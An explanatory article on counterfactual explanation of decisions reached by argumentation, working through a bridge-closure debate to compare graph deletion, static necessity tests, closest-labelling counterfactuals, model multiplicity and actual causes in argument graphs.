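# Counterfactual explanation of decisions made by argumentation and debate

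## Argument graphs and the questions that can be asked of them

A counterfactual explanation accounts for an outcome by describing how it would have differed if something else had been different. For example, a bank gives one when it tells a rejected applicant that a slightly higher income would have secured the loan. The same approach applies to decisions reached through debate, where one can ask whether the decision would have stood if one of the arguments had been missing, weaker or rejected. Computational argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence research, makes these questions precise. It represents a debate as a graph of arguments that attack and support each other and computes the outcome from the graph, so anyone can change the graph, recompute the outcome and compare the two results.

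In a debate system, several language models, or several copies of one model, propose answers to a question and criticise each other's reasons until the system returns a verdict. The verdict may come from a judge who reads the exchange or from a calculation over the arguments. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current systems use either a judge model or a simple rule for combining answers.

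### A debate about a bridge

Suppose a town's engineers meet to decide what to do about an old bridge. One proposes closing it. A colleague objects that the bridge passed inspection. Two others reply to the objection, one saying that the inspectors skipped the cables and the other that their gauge was faulty. Someone else makes the rival proposal to keep the bridge open, and nobody argues against that directly.

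The graph of the debate has five nodes. M is "close the bridge", G is "it passed inspection", A is "the cables were skipped", B is "the gauge was faulty" and N is "keep it open".

```
A (0.6) ──┐
          ├──> G (0.8) ───> M (0.5)        N (0.32)
B (0.5) ──┘
```

Each arrow represents an attack, meaning that the argument at its tail is a reason to reject the argument at its head. The number beside each letter is a base score, which measures from 0 to 1 how convincing the argument is before taking replies into account. The simplest kind of argument graph omits these scores and records only which arguments attack which. M is the topic argument, the one whose outcome needs explaining.

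### Which arguments survive

The simplest kind of graph goes back to Dung (1995), who set out to formalize the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best" in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. His argumentation framework is a pair consisting of a set of arguments and a relation on that set that records the attacks. Without N, the bridge debate becomes the set {A, B, G, M} with the attacks (A, G), (B, G) and (G, M). The framework leaves out everything else about an argument, including its wording, its author, and any premises and rules inside it.

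Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, credit this austerity for the theory's wide reach, which extends to logic programming and game theory. But they call it an oversimplification to treat the framework as a self-sufficient account of arguing. Dung's theory covers only the step between building the graph from what people know or say and drawing conclusions from the accepted arguments.

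A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. A set *defends* an argument if each of the argument's attackers is attacked by some member of the set. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is *admissible*. The bridge graph has nine conflict-free sets, which are {G} and the eight subsets of {A, B, M}, including the empty set. Seven of the nine are admissible. {G} is not, because G does not attack A or B, and {M} is not, because M does not attack G. {A, M} and {B, M} are both admissible, so either reply to the inspection is enough to defend M. Definitions of a necessary argument differ largely in how they treat this kind of redundancy.

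The same ideas are easier to apply with a labelling, which marks every argument as "in" (accepted), "out" (rejected) or "undecided". Caminada's *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation* requires that an argument be in exactly when all its attackers are out, and out exactly when at least one attacker is in. Any other argument is undecided. For a finite graph, Baroni and colleagues describe a procedure for finding one such labelling. It marks every argument without attackers as in, marks everything those arguments attack as out, and repeats on the remaining arguments until nothing changes. In the bridge graph this takes three steps.

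1. A and B have no attackers, so both are in.
2. G has an attacker that is in (it has two), so G is out.
3. M has only one attacker, G, and G is out, so M is in.

The proposal to close the bridge stands, and the accepted arguments form the set {A, B, M}.

An argumentation semantics is a rule that determines which arguments in a graph are accepted. Complete semantics allows every labelling that meets Caminada's two conditions. Grounded semantics selects the complete labelling that accepts as little as possible, and every graph has exactly one. Preferred semantics selects the complete labellings whose set of accepted arguments cannot be enlarged. Stable semantics selects the complete labellings that leave no argument undecided, and some graphs have no such labelling.

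All four semantics give the same answer on the bridge graph. Dung proved that they return the same single answer whenever a graph contains no endless chain of attackers, a condition that every finite graph without cycles satisfies. When a graph has cycles, the semantics can give different answers. Suppose instead that M and N attacked each other, as rival proposals might. A and B would still be in and G out, but there would now be three complete labellings: M in and N out, N in and M out, or both undecided. Grounded semantics would keep the labelling that leaves both undecided, while preferred and stable semantics would keep the other two.

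When a graph has several labellings, the question "would M still be accepted?" is ambiguous. *Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) therefore defines its counterfactual conditions in a strong version, which must hold in every labelling, and a weak version, which must hold in at least one. Under stable semantics, a graph can also have no labelling at all. For example, three arguments that attack each other in a ring have no stable labelling, so an edit that creates such a ring can leave no outcome to compare with the original.

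### Graphs with numbers

In the bridge example as drawn, N has no attackers, so any of these semantics would accept both N and M. Labels therefore cannot determine whether to close the bridge or keep it open, but numbers can.

A graded argument graph, called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), extends Dung's framework by adding support edges alongside attacks and giving each argument a base score. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) defines a QBAF as a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation, and a function from arguments to numbers between 0 and 1. A semantics for a QBAF turns base scores into final strengths. Most of the usual semantics do this in two stages for each argument. An aggregation function combines the strengths of its attackers and supporters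 into a single quantity, and an influence function uses that quantity to move the base score up or down.

*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) names DF-QuAD ("discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate") as one of the two most popular of these semantics, and all the calculations for the bridge example use it. *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) proposed it to fix a problem with an older rule, QuAD. Under QuAD, an argument with very strong attackers and no supporter could jump from strength 0 to a fairly high value when it gained one very weak supporter. Such a jump would be a problem in a counterfactual explanation because it would make a trivial remark look decisive.

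The DF-QuAD rule, which *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) sets out in full, first combines the final strengths s₁, s₂, … of an argument's attackers into one attacking force:

```
attack = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …
```

With no attackers the force is 0. The same formula, applied to the supporters, yields a supporting force. The larger of the two then decides which way the base score moves:

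```
if attack ≥ support:   strength = base × (1 − (attack − support))
if support > attack:   strength = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack)
```

The first formula has the same form as the one for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. Attackers with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to 0.8, and no number of attackers can take the total above 1. But the strengths are not probabilities, so a final strength of 0.42 does not mean that a claim has a 42 per cent chance of being true.

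The bridge graph contains no supports, so the calculation is short. A and B have no attackers and keep their base scores. Their combined force against G leaves

G = 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.16,

and G in turn attacks M, which leaves

M = 0.5 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.42.

N keeps its 0.32. M is stronger, and the decision is to close the bridge.

M's final strength is slightly below its base score of 0.5. In the labelled graph, G is out and has no further effect, but here a weakened G still lowers M's strength. A graded graph can therefore show changes that labels don't show, which is a large part of its appeal for explanation. The graph and the base scores also fully determine the final strengths, so each what-if question about them has a definite answer.

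How much that answer depends on the formula varies between examples. Alfano and colleagues apply several semantics to a small debate about AI and jobs, in which a claim with base score 0.5 has one attacker at 0.9 and two supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. The claim's final strength is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under the quadratic energy semantics and 0.41 under the Euler-based semantics. For a fourth semantics, modelled on neural networks, they print 0.62, but this must be an error, since their own formula gives 0.35 and a claim under net attack should not gain strength. Even with that correction, the highest value is more than twice the lowest. The bridge example is less sensitive to the choice of semantics. By the same paper's formulas, M has a strength of 0.42 under DF-QuAD, 0.44 under quadratic energy, 0.40 under the Euler-based semantics and 0.36 under the neural-network one, and it is stronger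 than N under all four.

Rago, Čyras and Toni show in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that, under DF-QuAD, a single attacker of strength 1 brings the attacking force to its maximum, regardless of the other attackers. Alfano and colleagues object that an argument with such an attacker and no supporter falls to 0 whatever its base score, and that one supporter of full strength cancels any number of attackers of full strength. This saturation can also cause a what-if test to miss an argument. If A had a base score of 1, G would be at 0 with or without B, and deleting B would change no other number in the graph.

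### Why recomputing a graph resembles a causal intervention

The idea of changing one thing and recomputing the rest comes from the study of causation. A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Some variables take their values from outside the model, and each of the others has one equation that determines its value from its direct causes. A model of a desk lamp might have variables for the switch, the bulb, and the light, which is on if the switch is on and the bulb works.

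An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant, leaves the other equations unchanged and recomputes everything. This differs from learning the variable's value. Someone who notices that a lamp is dark may infer that its switch is off, but someone who darkens the lamp by throwing a blanket over it can infer nothing about the switch, which stays where it was. An intervention can change a variable's effects but not its causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a causal model can be used to predict the effects of interventions and to determine the truth, or the probability, of counterfactual claims about the system.

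An argument graph has the same structure. Each argument is a variable, its attackers and supporters are its direct causes, and the semantics determines the equations. Liu and colleagues apply this to Dung's framework by giving each argument an equation that returns "in" if all its attackers are out, "out" if some attacker is in, and "undecided" otherwise. They prove that the labellings that satisfy all the equations are exactly the complete labellings of the graph. They intervene by replacing the equation of one or more arguments with a constant label.

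If we fix G at "in" in the bridge graph, A and B keep their own equations and stay in. M now has an attacker that is in, so M is out. This is not a complete labelling of the original graph, because G is accepted despite having two accepted attackers. We allow this deliberately, to separate how accepting G affects M from how G could have come to be accepted.

Jin and colleagues prove a similar result for graded graphs. They work with tree-shaped graphs, in which each argument bears on exactly one other. They treat the base scores as external inputs and show that the final strengths then form a deterministic structural causal model. Their intervention deletes the edge from an argument to the one it bears on, which cuts off that argument and everything that reaches the main claim through it.

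The likeness is imperfect because the usual causal model has no cycles and therefore has one solution, while an argument graph with cycles may have several, as in the variant where M and N attack each other. Adding an argument also enlarges the model instead of only replacing an equation.

A more important reservation is that the causal claims describe only the calculation. Intervening on A shows what the formula would have returned without the point about the cables, not what would have happened had the inspectors looked at the cables. Jin and colleagues similarly say that interventions on the graph can trace how their system arrived at a decision but cannot show whether the decision agrees with outside reality.

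### Kinds of what-if question

Asking what would have happened "without" an argument, or "if it had been different", can mean several things, each corresponding to a different edit of the graph. The table applies one edit of each kind to the bridge example. N stays at 0.32 throughout.

| Kind of change | Example | Edit | M afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an argument | Nobody mentions the inspection | Remove G and its edges | 0.50 |
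| Add an argument | Someone casts doubt on the claim about the gauge | New argument (0.4) attacks B | 0.39 |
| Force a status | The meeting accepts the inspection whatever the replies | Hold G at strength 1, or "in" | 0, or "out" |
| Change a base score | The inspection carries less authority | Lower G from 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.46 |
| Delete an edge | Passing inspection is no reason against closure | Remove the attack of G on M | 0.50 |
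| Change several at once | Neither reply to the inspection comes up | Remove both A and B | 0.10 |

Some of these edits have the same effect in a graph this small. Removing G affects M in the same way as removing G's attack on M, because G attacks nothing else. If G also attacked a proposal to repair the bridge, deleting G would help that proposal too, but deleting only the attack on M would not. Lowering an argument's base score to 0 has the same effect as deleting it only if the argument has no supporters. Under DF-QuAD, an argument with a base score of 0, a supporter at 0.7 and no attackers ends at 0.7 and still attacks the same arguments.

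Another option is to reject an argument, which can mean more than one thing. According to Liu and colleagues, Chiaki Sakama rejects an accepted argument by adding a new, unattacked argument that attacks it, and accepts a rejected one by deleting all the attacks on it. Liu and colleagues instead change the argument's label directly. The two methods give the same result on the bridge graph, where G becomes accepted and M rejected whether one deletes the attacks by A and B or fixes G at "in". But Liu and colleagues can also hold other arguments at their actual labels while changing the suspected cause, which Sakama's edits don't allow.

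Two works can thus give different counterfactual explanations of the same verdict without either being wrong, because they permit different edits to the graph. Jin and colleagues delete edges. In *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) keep the graph's structure fixed and change only the base scores of arguments that the user has declared open to change.

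A principle called directionality, which Kampik and colleagues cite, limits the search for a revealing edit. All the usual two-stage semantics satisfy it. Under directionality, a new attack or support can affect only the argument it points to and those further along the arrows. So no change to A, B or G can change N's strength, and an argument with no path to M cannot explain M's strength. Among the arguments that do have a path to M, the number of possible edits grows quickly when several can change together. The bridge graph has three such arguments, which give seven non-empty sets to delete, while twenty would give more than a million.

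### One claim's status and the choice between claims

A what-if question must also specify the outcome to be explained, such as M's acceptance, its strength of 0.42, or its win over other options. In a labelled graph with a single topic argument, the only outcome to explain is that argument's status. Most decisions, however, choose among options, so a claim's strength can change without affecting the decision, and a claim can also lose while its own strength stays the same.

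Both things happen in the bridge example. Lowering the base score of B from 0.5 to 0.3 raises G to 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.224 and reduces M to about 0.39. An explanation of M's strength must include this change, but the bridge still closes. If B is restored and N rises from 0.32 to 0.45, the bridge stays open, even though M remains at 0.42 and every argument for and against it is unchanged. An explanation limited to the arguments around M could not account for this change.

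Rago, Toni and colleagues use an engineering design case in which a room's ventilation can be controlled by a central building management system or by the users. Every option and argument has a base score of 0.5. Central control has two supporting arguments, one of which faces three objections, and its final score is about 0.77. User control has one argument for it and one against it, the danger that negligent users cause losses, and its final score is 0.5. Deleting the point about negligence raises user control to 0.75, more than deleting anything else in the graph would, but the option still loses by less than 0.02. The point about negligence therefore explains why user control scored so low, but explaining why it lost requires a different answer, or at least a larger change.

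In Kampik and colleagues' definition, the user states a desired ordering of the claims, and the explanation is a set of new base scores that produces that ordering. Questions about how to bring a single claim to a given strength are a special case. The bridge example suggests why. No edit to A, B or G changes N's strength, so N acts as a fixed threshold of 0.32, and M wins if its strength exceeds that.

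## Was this argument necessary? Deletion, static tests and closest alternatives

Three people at the bridge meeting might each mean something different by asking whether A, the point about the cables, was necessary. The engineer who raised it may want to know whether the town would have decided otherwise if she had kept quiet. The clerk who writes up the decision may want to know whether A can be left out of the written reasons. A councillor who dislikes the decision may want to know whether the same arguments could have supported another one. Researchers have developed a separate method for each question. All three work on labelled graphs, so this section makes almost no use of the base scores. In the bridge graph's only complete labelling, A, B and M are in and G is out.

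### Changing the graph and recomputing

Answering the engineer's question requires changing the graph. Sakama (2014), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Argumentation Frameworks*, starts from an accepted argument and asks what would follow if it were rejected. He rejects an argument by adding an unattacked attacker and accepts one by deleting every attack on it. All other arguments keep their attackers and are labelled by the usual rules. Liu and colleagues borrow a third update from Tjitze Rienstra, which makes an argument X undecided by deleting every attack on X and then making X attack itself. X cannot be labelled in, because it would have an attacker that is in. It cannot be labelled out either, because its only attacker would then be out, and X would have to be in.

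In a labelled graph, rejecting an argument has the same effect on the other arguments as deleting it, because an attacker labelled out has no influence on its target. In a graded graph the two can differ, because a supporter may keep the rejected argument strong enough to weaken the arguments it attacks.

Sakama expresses the results as conditionals, such as "if A were rejected, M would be accepted", and bases them on the philosopher David Lewis's logic. For Lewis, "if P were so, Q would be so" is true when Q holds in the possible worlds most similar to the actual one among those where P holds. Sakama replaces possible worlds with changed graphs. According to Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2024), who propose a different method in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, he requires the new graph to reject the argument and otherwise stay as close as possible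 to the original.

Lewis's logic also has a weaker conditional, "if P were so, Q might be so", which is true when Q holds in at least some of the most similar worlds. Sakama likewise defines two conditionals. The same distinction applies to a graph with several labellings, because M may be labelled in by some and not by others. The bridge graph has only one labelling before each update and only one after it, so the "would" and "might" conditionals are either both true or both false.

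To reject A, one adds an unattacked argument that attacks it. B is still in, so G is still out and M is still in. Rejecting B instead gives the same result. Removing either the engineer's point about the cables or her colleague's point about the gauge, on its own, would not have changed the decision.

Liu and colleagues classify Sakama's method as a but-for test and show that neither reply passes it in a graph of exactly this shape. The test picks out G, the inspection objection, because accepting G would make M out. M therefore depends on the objection failing, but not on either of the replies that made it fail. M also does not depend on anyone having raised the objection, since M stays in when G is deleted from the graph. Asking what would happen if a rejected argument had been accepted can therefore give a different answer from asking what would happen if nobody had made it.

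This answers the engineer correctly, since the bridge would still close if she alone had kept quiet. But it is a poor way to assign credit, because it gives neither reply any influence even though M would be defeated if both were removed. This is overdetermination, and the usual remedy is to change several arguments together.

The same kind of edit can also help someone who wants a particular result. Researchers who study *enforcement*, which Alfano and colleagues mention as a related problem, look for changes to the graph that would give an argument a chosen status. An opponent of closure could use enforcement to find which replies to attack.

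### Necessary and sufficient arguments in an unchanged graph

The clerk can find out which of the recorded arguments a defence of the decision has to use without imagining a different debate. In *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, Borg and Bex (2020) do this by examining the admissible sets of the graph as it stands. They start from findings in the social sciences that people select one explanation from many possible ones, using criteria such as simplicity, necessity and sufficiency. Without selection, an explanation of M would list every accepted argument that defends it, here A and B.

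Their definitions rely on a notion of relevance. An argument X is relevant to M if a chain of attacks leads from X to M and X does not attack itself. Borg and Bex then define two properties:

- A set of arguments is *sufficient* for M if all its members are relevant to M, it is conflict-free, and it defends M against all attackers.
- An argument X is *necessary* for M if it is relevant to M and every admissible set that contains M also contains X.

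Three admissible sets in the bridge graph contain M, namely {A, M}, {B, M} and {A, B, M}. Neither A nor B is necessary, because {B, M} omits A and {A, M} omits B. The sufficient sets are {A}, {B} and {A, B}. The clerk can therefore leave either the cables or the gauge out of the reasons, but not both.

Under the strict definition, M has no necessary arguments. M belongs to every admissible set that contains M, but no chain of attacks leads from M back to itself, so it is not relevant to itself. Liu and colleagues treat every argument as relevant to itself and report the topic argument as the only necessary one, but the clerk learns equally little from either result.

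For any accepted argument that has attackers, the necessary arguments are exactly those that all its sufficient sets share. This follows from combining two of Borg and Bex's results, and it means that their notion of necessity measures whether an objection has only one possible answer. In one of their examples, an argument has two attackers, each of which faces a single reply. Both replies are necessary, and together they are sufficient. The bridge debate instead has one objection and two replies. For an unattacked argument such as N, there is nothing to explain under either definition.

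The definitions also have the practical advantage of referring only to admissible sets, so the explanation for an accepted argument is the same whichever of the usual semantics was used. For example, the accepted arguments may differ between the grounded and preferred semantics, but an argument accepted under both has the same necessary arguments.

The definition of sufficiency leaves unclear whether a sufficient set must also defend its own members. In one example, Borg and Bex count a set as sufficient although it has no answer to an attack on its only member. Yet they also prove that every sufficient set is admissible, which requires it to answer such attacks. Liu and colleagues include this requirement in their definition, which seems the better choice because a defence that fails against the next objection is hardly sufficient. The requirement doesn't change the result for the bridge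 graph because nothing attacks A or B.

For rejected arguments, Borg and Bex do change the graph and recompute. An argument X is necessary for the rejection of an argument Y if X is relevant to Y and deleting X from the graph makes Y accepted. Suppose the clerk must explain why the inspection objection, G, failed. Deleting A leaves B attacking G, and deleting B leaves A attacking it, so neither reply is necessary for G's rejection, though each is sufficient. Borg and Bex prove that a rejected argument can lack a necessary reason in this way only if it has at least two direct attackers.

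### Where deletion and the static test disagree

On the bridge graph the two methods agree that neither A nor B was necessary, but a small change to the debate separates them. Suppose the inspection report claims to list every cable, so that G attacks A in return. The graph now looks like this:

```
A <──> G ───> M
       ^
       │
       B
```

Nothing attacks B, so B is in and G is out. A and M are therefore in, as before, and the graph still has only one complete labelling.

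Under Borg and Bex's definition, B is still not necessary for M, because the set {A, M} is admissible without B. A attacks its attacker G and so defends both itself and M.

Rejecting B leaves A and G attacking each other with nothing to break the tie, so the graph has three complete labellings. In one, A and M are in; in another, G is in and M is out; in the third, all three are undecided. Under grounded semantics, M changes from accepted to undecided. If A is rejected instead, B still defeats G and M stays in. Deletion therefore distinguishes two replies, A and B, that the static test treats alike. In a graph of the same shape, Liu and colleagues also find that M's counterpart can lose its acceptance when B's counterpart is rejected, but not when A's is.

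This is because admissibility is a lower standard than acceptance under grounded semantics. A set of arguments is admissible if it can answer every attack, even if the attackers can also answer back. With A alone, both the supporters of closure and their opponents would have a defensible position, and B settles which side wins. A clerk who wants a coherent written defence can therefore use A by itself, but that does not mean the meeting would have reached the same decision on A alone.

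Conversely, an argument can be statically necessary even though the topic argument would still be accepted if that argument were rejected. This happens in preemption, where the argument also blocks a backup defence that its rejection would make available. The static test keeps the argument's attack on the backup in the graph, even for sets that omit the argument, so the backup stays blocked.

### The closest alternative outcome

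The method of Alfano and colleagues addresses the councillor's question of whether the arguments already put forward could support another decision. Like Borg and Bex, they leave the graph unchanged, but they compare whole labellings of it, looking for a similar labelling rather than a similar graph as Sakama does. Liu and colleagues trace this method to Lewis as well.

They define the distance between two labellings L and L′ as the number of arguments that have different labels in them:

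```
δ(L, L′) = number of arguments a with L(a) ≠ L′(a)
```

Given an actual labelling L and a goal argument g, a *counterfactual* is a labelling under the same semantics that gives g a different label and is otherwise as close to L as possible. A *semifactual* is one that keeps the label of g and is as far from L as possible. Semifactuals correspond to "even if" statements and show how much else could change without changing the label of g.

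In the paper's example, a chef offers fish or meat and white or red wine, but never serves white wine with meat. The graph has attacks in both directions between fish and meat and between white and red, and one attack from meat to white. Its three stable labellings correspond to fish with white wine, fish with red and meat with red. The chef suggests meat with red wine, and the customer refuses meat. Fish with red differs from the suggestion in two labels and fish with white in four, so fish with red is the closer alternative and therefore the counterfactual. If another customer wants to keep the red wine but have everything else as different as possible, fish with red is also the semifactual.

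A counterfactual need not be unique. In the published version of the paper by Alfano and colleagues, the chef also offers pasta, again without white wine, so meat with red wine has two equally close alternatives. The relation is also not symmetric. If the chef had started with fish and white wine, the closest menu with meat would be meat with red, the only menu with meat. But if the chef starts with meat and red wine, the closest menu without meat is not fish with white.

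Counting changed labels gives a change from in to undecided the same weight as a change from in to out. Alfano and colleagues therefore allow other distances, including one that assigns 2 to a switch between in and out and 1 to a switch to or from undecided. With this distance, the closest alternative in the original menu under complete semantics is a labelling that keeps the red wine and leaves both fish and meat undecided, which a diner may find unhelpful. They also allow a stricter condition on the goal, which requires an accepted argument to become rejected and not merely undecided. Fish with red is then the closest alternative again.

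The councillor gets no counterfactual for the bridge decision, because the graph has only one complete labelling and M is in there. The only semifactual is that same labelling, at distance 0. Alfano and colleagues point out that the method never yields a counterfactual under grounded semantics, which always selects exactly one labelling. Dung's uniqueness result extends this to every semantics discussed here when the graph is finite and has no cycles. This seriously limits the method's use for debates, because if each argument attacks only earlier ones, the graph cannot contain a cycle, however long the debate goes on.

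Liu and colleagues count this against the method. They consider it a basic requirement that an accepted argument should have an explanation, and they find it counterintuitive that M's acceptance should have no identifiable cause. The objection is sound if the purpose is to find causes. But the councillor did not ask for a cause, and "none" is an informative answer to what else these arguments could support. It means that anyone who wants a different decision must add a new argument or challenge an attack already in the graph.

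The method becomes more useful when the rival proposals M and N attack each other, which leaves two labellings under preferred or stable semantics. If we start from the labelling that closes the bridge, the counterfactual for M is the labelling with N in and M out. Its distance is 2 because only M and N change labels, while A, B and G keep theirs. The councillor learns that a reasonable person could accept both criticisms of the inspection and still keep the bridge open. Deleting A or B would not show this, because neither deletion changes the choice between M and N. If G's rejection is the goal, the same labelling is a semifactual, because the inspection objection still fails even if the town keeps the bridge open.

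### What it costs to find a closest labelling

A graph can have very many labellings, so finding the closest one may be hard. Alfano and colleagues classify the difficulty of several versions of the task. A problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. It is in NP if a polynomial algorithm can check a proposed solution, and in coNP if one can check a proposed counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ are the corresponding classes one level up, where the check itself may be as hard as solving a problem in NP. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class.

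The results cover four semantics, three of which have already been introduced. The fourth, semi-stable semantics, selects the complete labellings with a minimal set of undecided arguments, meaning that no other complete labelling leaves only a proper subset of those arguments undecided.

| Question | Complete, stable | Preferred, semi-stable |
|---|---|---|
| Does some labelling within distance k change the goal's label? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
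| Is this labelling a counterfactual? | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is another argument in under at least one counterfactual? | NP-hard, in Θ₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ-hard, in Θ₃ᵖ |
| Is another argument in under every counterfactual? | coNP-hard, in Θ₂ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ-hard, in Θ₃ᵖ |

A problem in Θ₂ᵖ is solvable in polynomial time with a logarithmic number of calls to a solver for NP problems. Θ₃ᵖ is defined the same way, but with a solver for Σ₂ᵖ problems. The same bounds hold for the corresponding semifactual problems and for variants with other distances, stricter conditions on the goal or several goals at once.

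The columns differ because some semantics make a labelling harder to check. To find out whether an alternative exists, one can guess a labelling, confirm that it changes the goal and count the changed labels. One must also confirm that the labelling fits the semantics. This is easy for complete and stable labellings but coNP-complete for preferred ones, because one must rule out every labelling that accepts more. Under every semantics in the table, verifying a counterfactual also requires showing that no closer labelling changes the goal. Under complete and stable semantics, this raises the verification problem from P to coNP-complete.

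The hardness proof for stable semantics takes any graph and adds an argument g that attacks, and is attacked by, every other argument. One stable labelling has g in and everything else out. Another, with g out, exists exactly when the original graph has a stable labelling, which is NP-complete to decide. In the worst case, deciding whether any alternative exists is therefore as hard as finding a stable labelling from scratch. Testing a deletion under grounded semantics takes much less computation, since it needs only one edit and one run of the labelling procedure, both in polynomial time.

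To compute the explanations in practice, Alfano and colleagues use answer set programming. A programmer writes facts and rules that describe what counts as a solution, and a solver finds the sets of statements, called answer sets, that satisfy them. For counterfactuals, their program has five parts:

1. Facts list the arguments and attacks.
2. Rules encode the semantics. For stable semantics, they make each argument in or out, forbid attacks between two arguments that are in, and require every argument that is out to have an attacker that is in.
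3. A constraint forbids the goal's current label.
4. For each other argument, a rule adds a marker if its label differs from the actual one.
5. A preference tells the solver to return the answer sets with the fewest markers.

For semifactuals, the constraint instead requires the goal to keep its current label, and the markers attach to arguments whose labels stay the same. The solver again minimises the markers, so it finds the labellings with the most changes. The authors run the program with *asprin*, a system for stating preferences among answer sets, and prove that the procedure returns all the counterfactuals or semifactuals and nothing else.

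### When several models are equally good

The discussion so far has assumed a single graph that everyone accepts. In practice, people may disagree about whether one argument attacks another, or may weigh the same evidence differently, and end up with several graphs, none clearly better than the rest. Alfano, Gould and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation*. In machine learning, "model multiplicity" means that several models perform equally well on a task but give different answers in some cases.

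Their opening example is a bank with three equally accurate models, all of which reject a loan application. Asking for less than £10,000 would change only one model's decision, while choosing a term of more than ten years would change all three. The longer term is clearly the better advice, but distance alone cannot separate the two suggestions because each changes one feature.

The paper defines four kinds of counterfactual using two quantifiers, one concerning agreement on the original case and the other concerning which models must change their output. In all four, the changed case must lie within a given distance of the original.

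| Kind | Agreement on the original case | Models whose output changes |
|---|---|---|
| ∀∀ | All models agree | All of them |
| ∀∃ | All models agree | At least one |
| ∃∀ | Some group of models agrees | Every model in the group |
| ∃∃ | Some group of models agrees | At least one in the group |

The last two kinds are equivalent, because a group can consist of a single model. Every ∀∀-counterfactual is also a ∀∃-counterfactual, and every ∀∃-counterfactual is also an ∃∀-counterfactual, so three levels of strength remain. In the loan example, the longer term is a ∀∀-counterfactual, while the smaller loan is only a ∀∃-counterfactual.

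A numerical version counts the groups of models that agree on the original case and all change their output. The count includes the empty group, so the smaller loan scores 2 and the longer term scores 8. When all the models agree at first and m of them change, the score is 2 to the power m. The score therefore gives more information than m only when the models disagree on the original case.

To apply this to argumentation, the paper treats each graph as a model and a set of arguments as its input. In one example, Alex is accused of robbery and Bob may or may not testify. It is also uncertain whether the jury would take Bob's testimony into account, so there are three possible graphs. The set {"Alex will not be found guilty", "Bob will testify"} is not a stable set of accepted arguments in any of them, but removing "Bob will testify" leaves a set that is stable in all three. The paper concludes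 that if Bob does not testify, Alex will not be found guilty in any scenario. This conclusion goes further than the calculation, which changes only the set being tested, not the graphs. Like the closest-labelling method, the calculation identifies an acceptable combination of statements but does not show the effect of Bob's silence.

Their medical example is closer to deletion. Three clinicians use the same six past cases to assess a new patient but give priority to different symptoms. For each clinician, the past cases become arguments in a graph, where more exceptional cases attack less exceptional ones with the opposite outcome. All three graphs classify the patient as being in poor health. The counterfactual explanation identifies which past cases one would have to disregard to reverse this assessment. Removing one particular case changes the result for two of the clinicians, and removing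 a suitable pair changes it for all three. Users can choose between a smaller change that convinces two clinicians and a larger one that convinces all three.

For graphs under grounded semantics, deciding whether any of the four kinds of counterfactual exists provably takes polynomial time, as does verifying one. For the numerical version, this has been proved only at the extremes of the scale. Between those extremes, the existence problem is in NP, and verifying a closest counterfactual is in coNP.

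The same trade-off appears in the bridge debate if the engineers disagree about B. Some think the faulty gauge discredits the inspection. Others think the inspectors relied on a second instrument, so the graph for this second group of engineers omits B's attack on G. Both graphs accept M. Removing A changes the outcome only in the graph without B's attack, so it is a ∀∃-counterfactual at distance 1. Removing both A and B changes the outcome in both graphs, so it is a ∀∀-counterfactual at distance 2. The engineer who raised the point about the cables can therefore be told that her point was necessary for the decision if the inspectors had a second instrument, but not if the faulty gauge discredits the inspection.

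## Actual causes: changing some arguments while holding others fixed

Under the but-for test, neither A nor B is a cause of the decision to close the bridge, although M fails if both A and B fail. Researchers studying causation faced the same problem long before those studying argumentation did. They use the term *actual cause* for a particular fact that helped bring about a particular outcome, such as one man's smoking when it contributed to his cancer, rather than for a general law about smoking and cancer. The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl gave the most influential definition in *Causes and Explanations*, and in June 2026 Liu and colleagues applied a later version of it to argument graphs. Their method can change several arguments together while holding others at their actual labels.

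### Three conditions for a cause

The method represents each argument's acceptance rule as an equation. The bridge graph has four:

```
A = in
B = in
G = in if A and B are both out, out if A or B is in, otherwise undecided
M = in if G is out, out if G is in, otherwise undecided
```

To reject A, one changes the first line to "A = out" and leaves the other three alone. Liu and colleagues prove that several such interventions give the same result in any order, and that each one matches one of the graph edits of Sakama and Rienstra. The earlier methods did not distinguish suspected causes, which receive new labels, from *witnesses*, which keep their actual labels even where their equations would now return something else.

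Suppose M is in under some labelling L, and let X be a set of arguments with the labels they have in L. X is an actual cause of M's acceptance if it meets three conditions:

1. *Actuality.* The arguments in X really have those labels in L, and M really is in.
2. *The modified counterfactual condition.* M is no longer in after some change to the label of at least one argument in X, while some set W of witnesses keeps its labels from L. W may be empty, and it cannot include M or any member of X.
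3. *Minimality.* No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

On the bridge graph, A alone is not a cause of M's acceptance, because rejecting A leaves M in. Adding a witness does not change this, since the only candidates are B and G, and holding B at "in" or G at "out" only helps keep M in. B alone is not a cause for the same reason. Rejecting both A and B puts G in and M out, so together they are a cause. The definition also returns two less interesting causes, the rejection of G and the acceptance of M itself.

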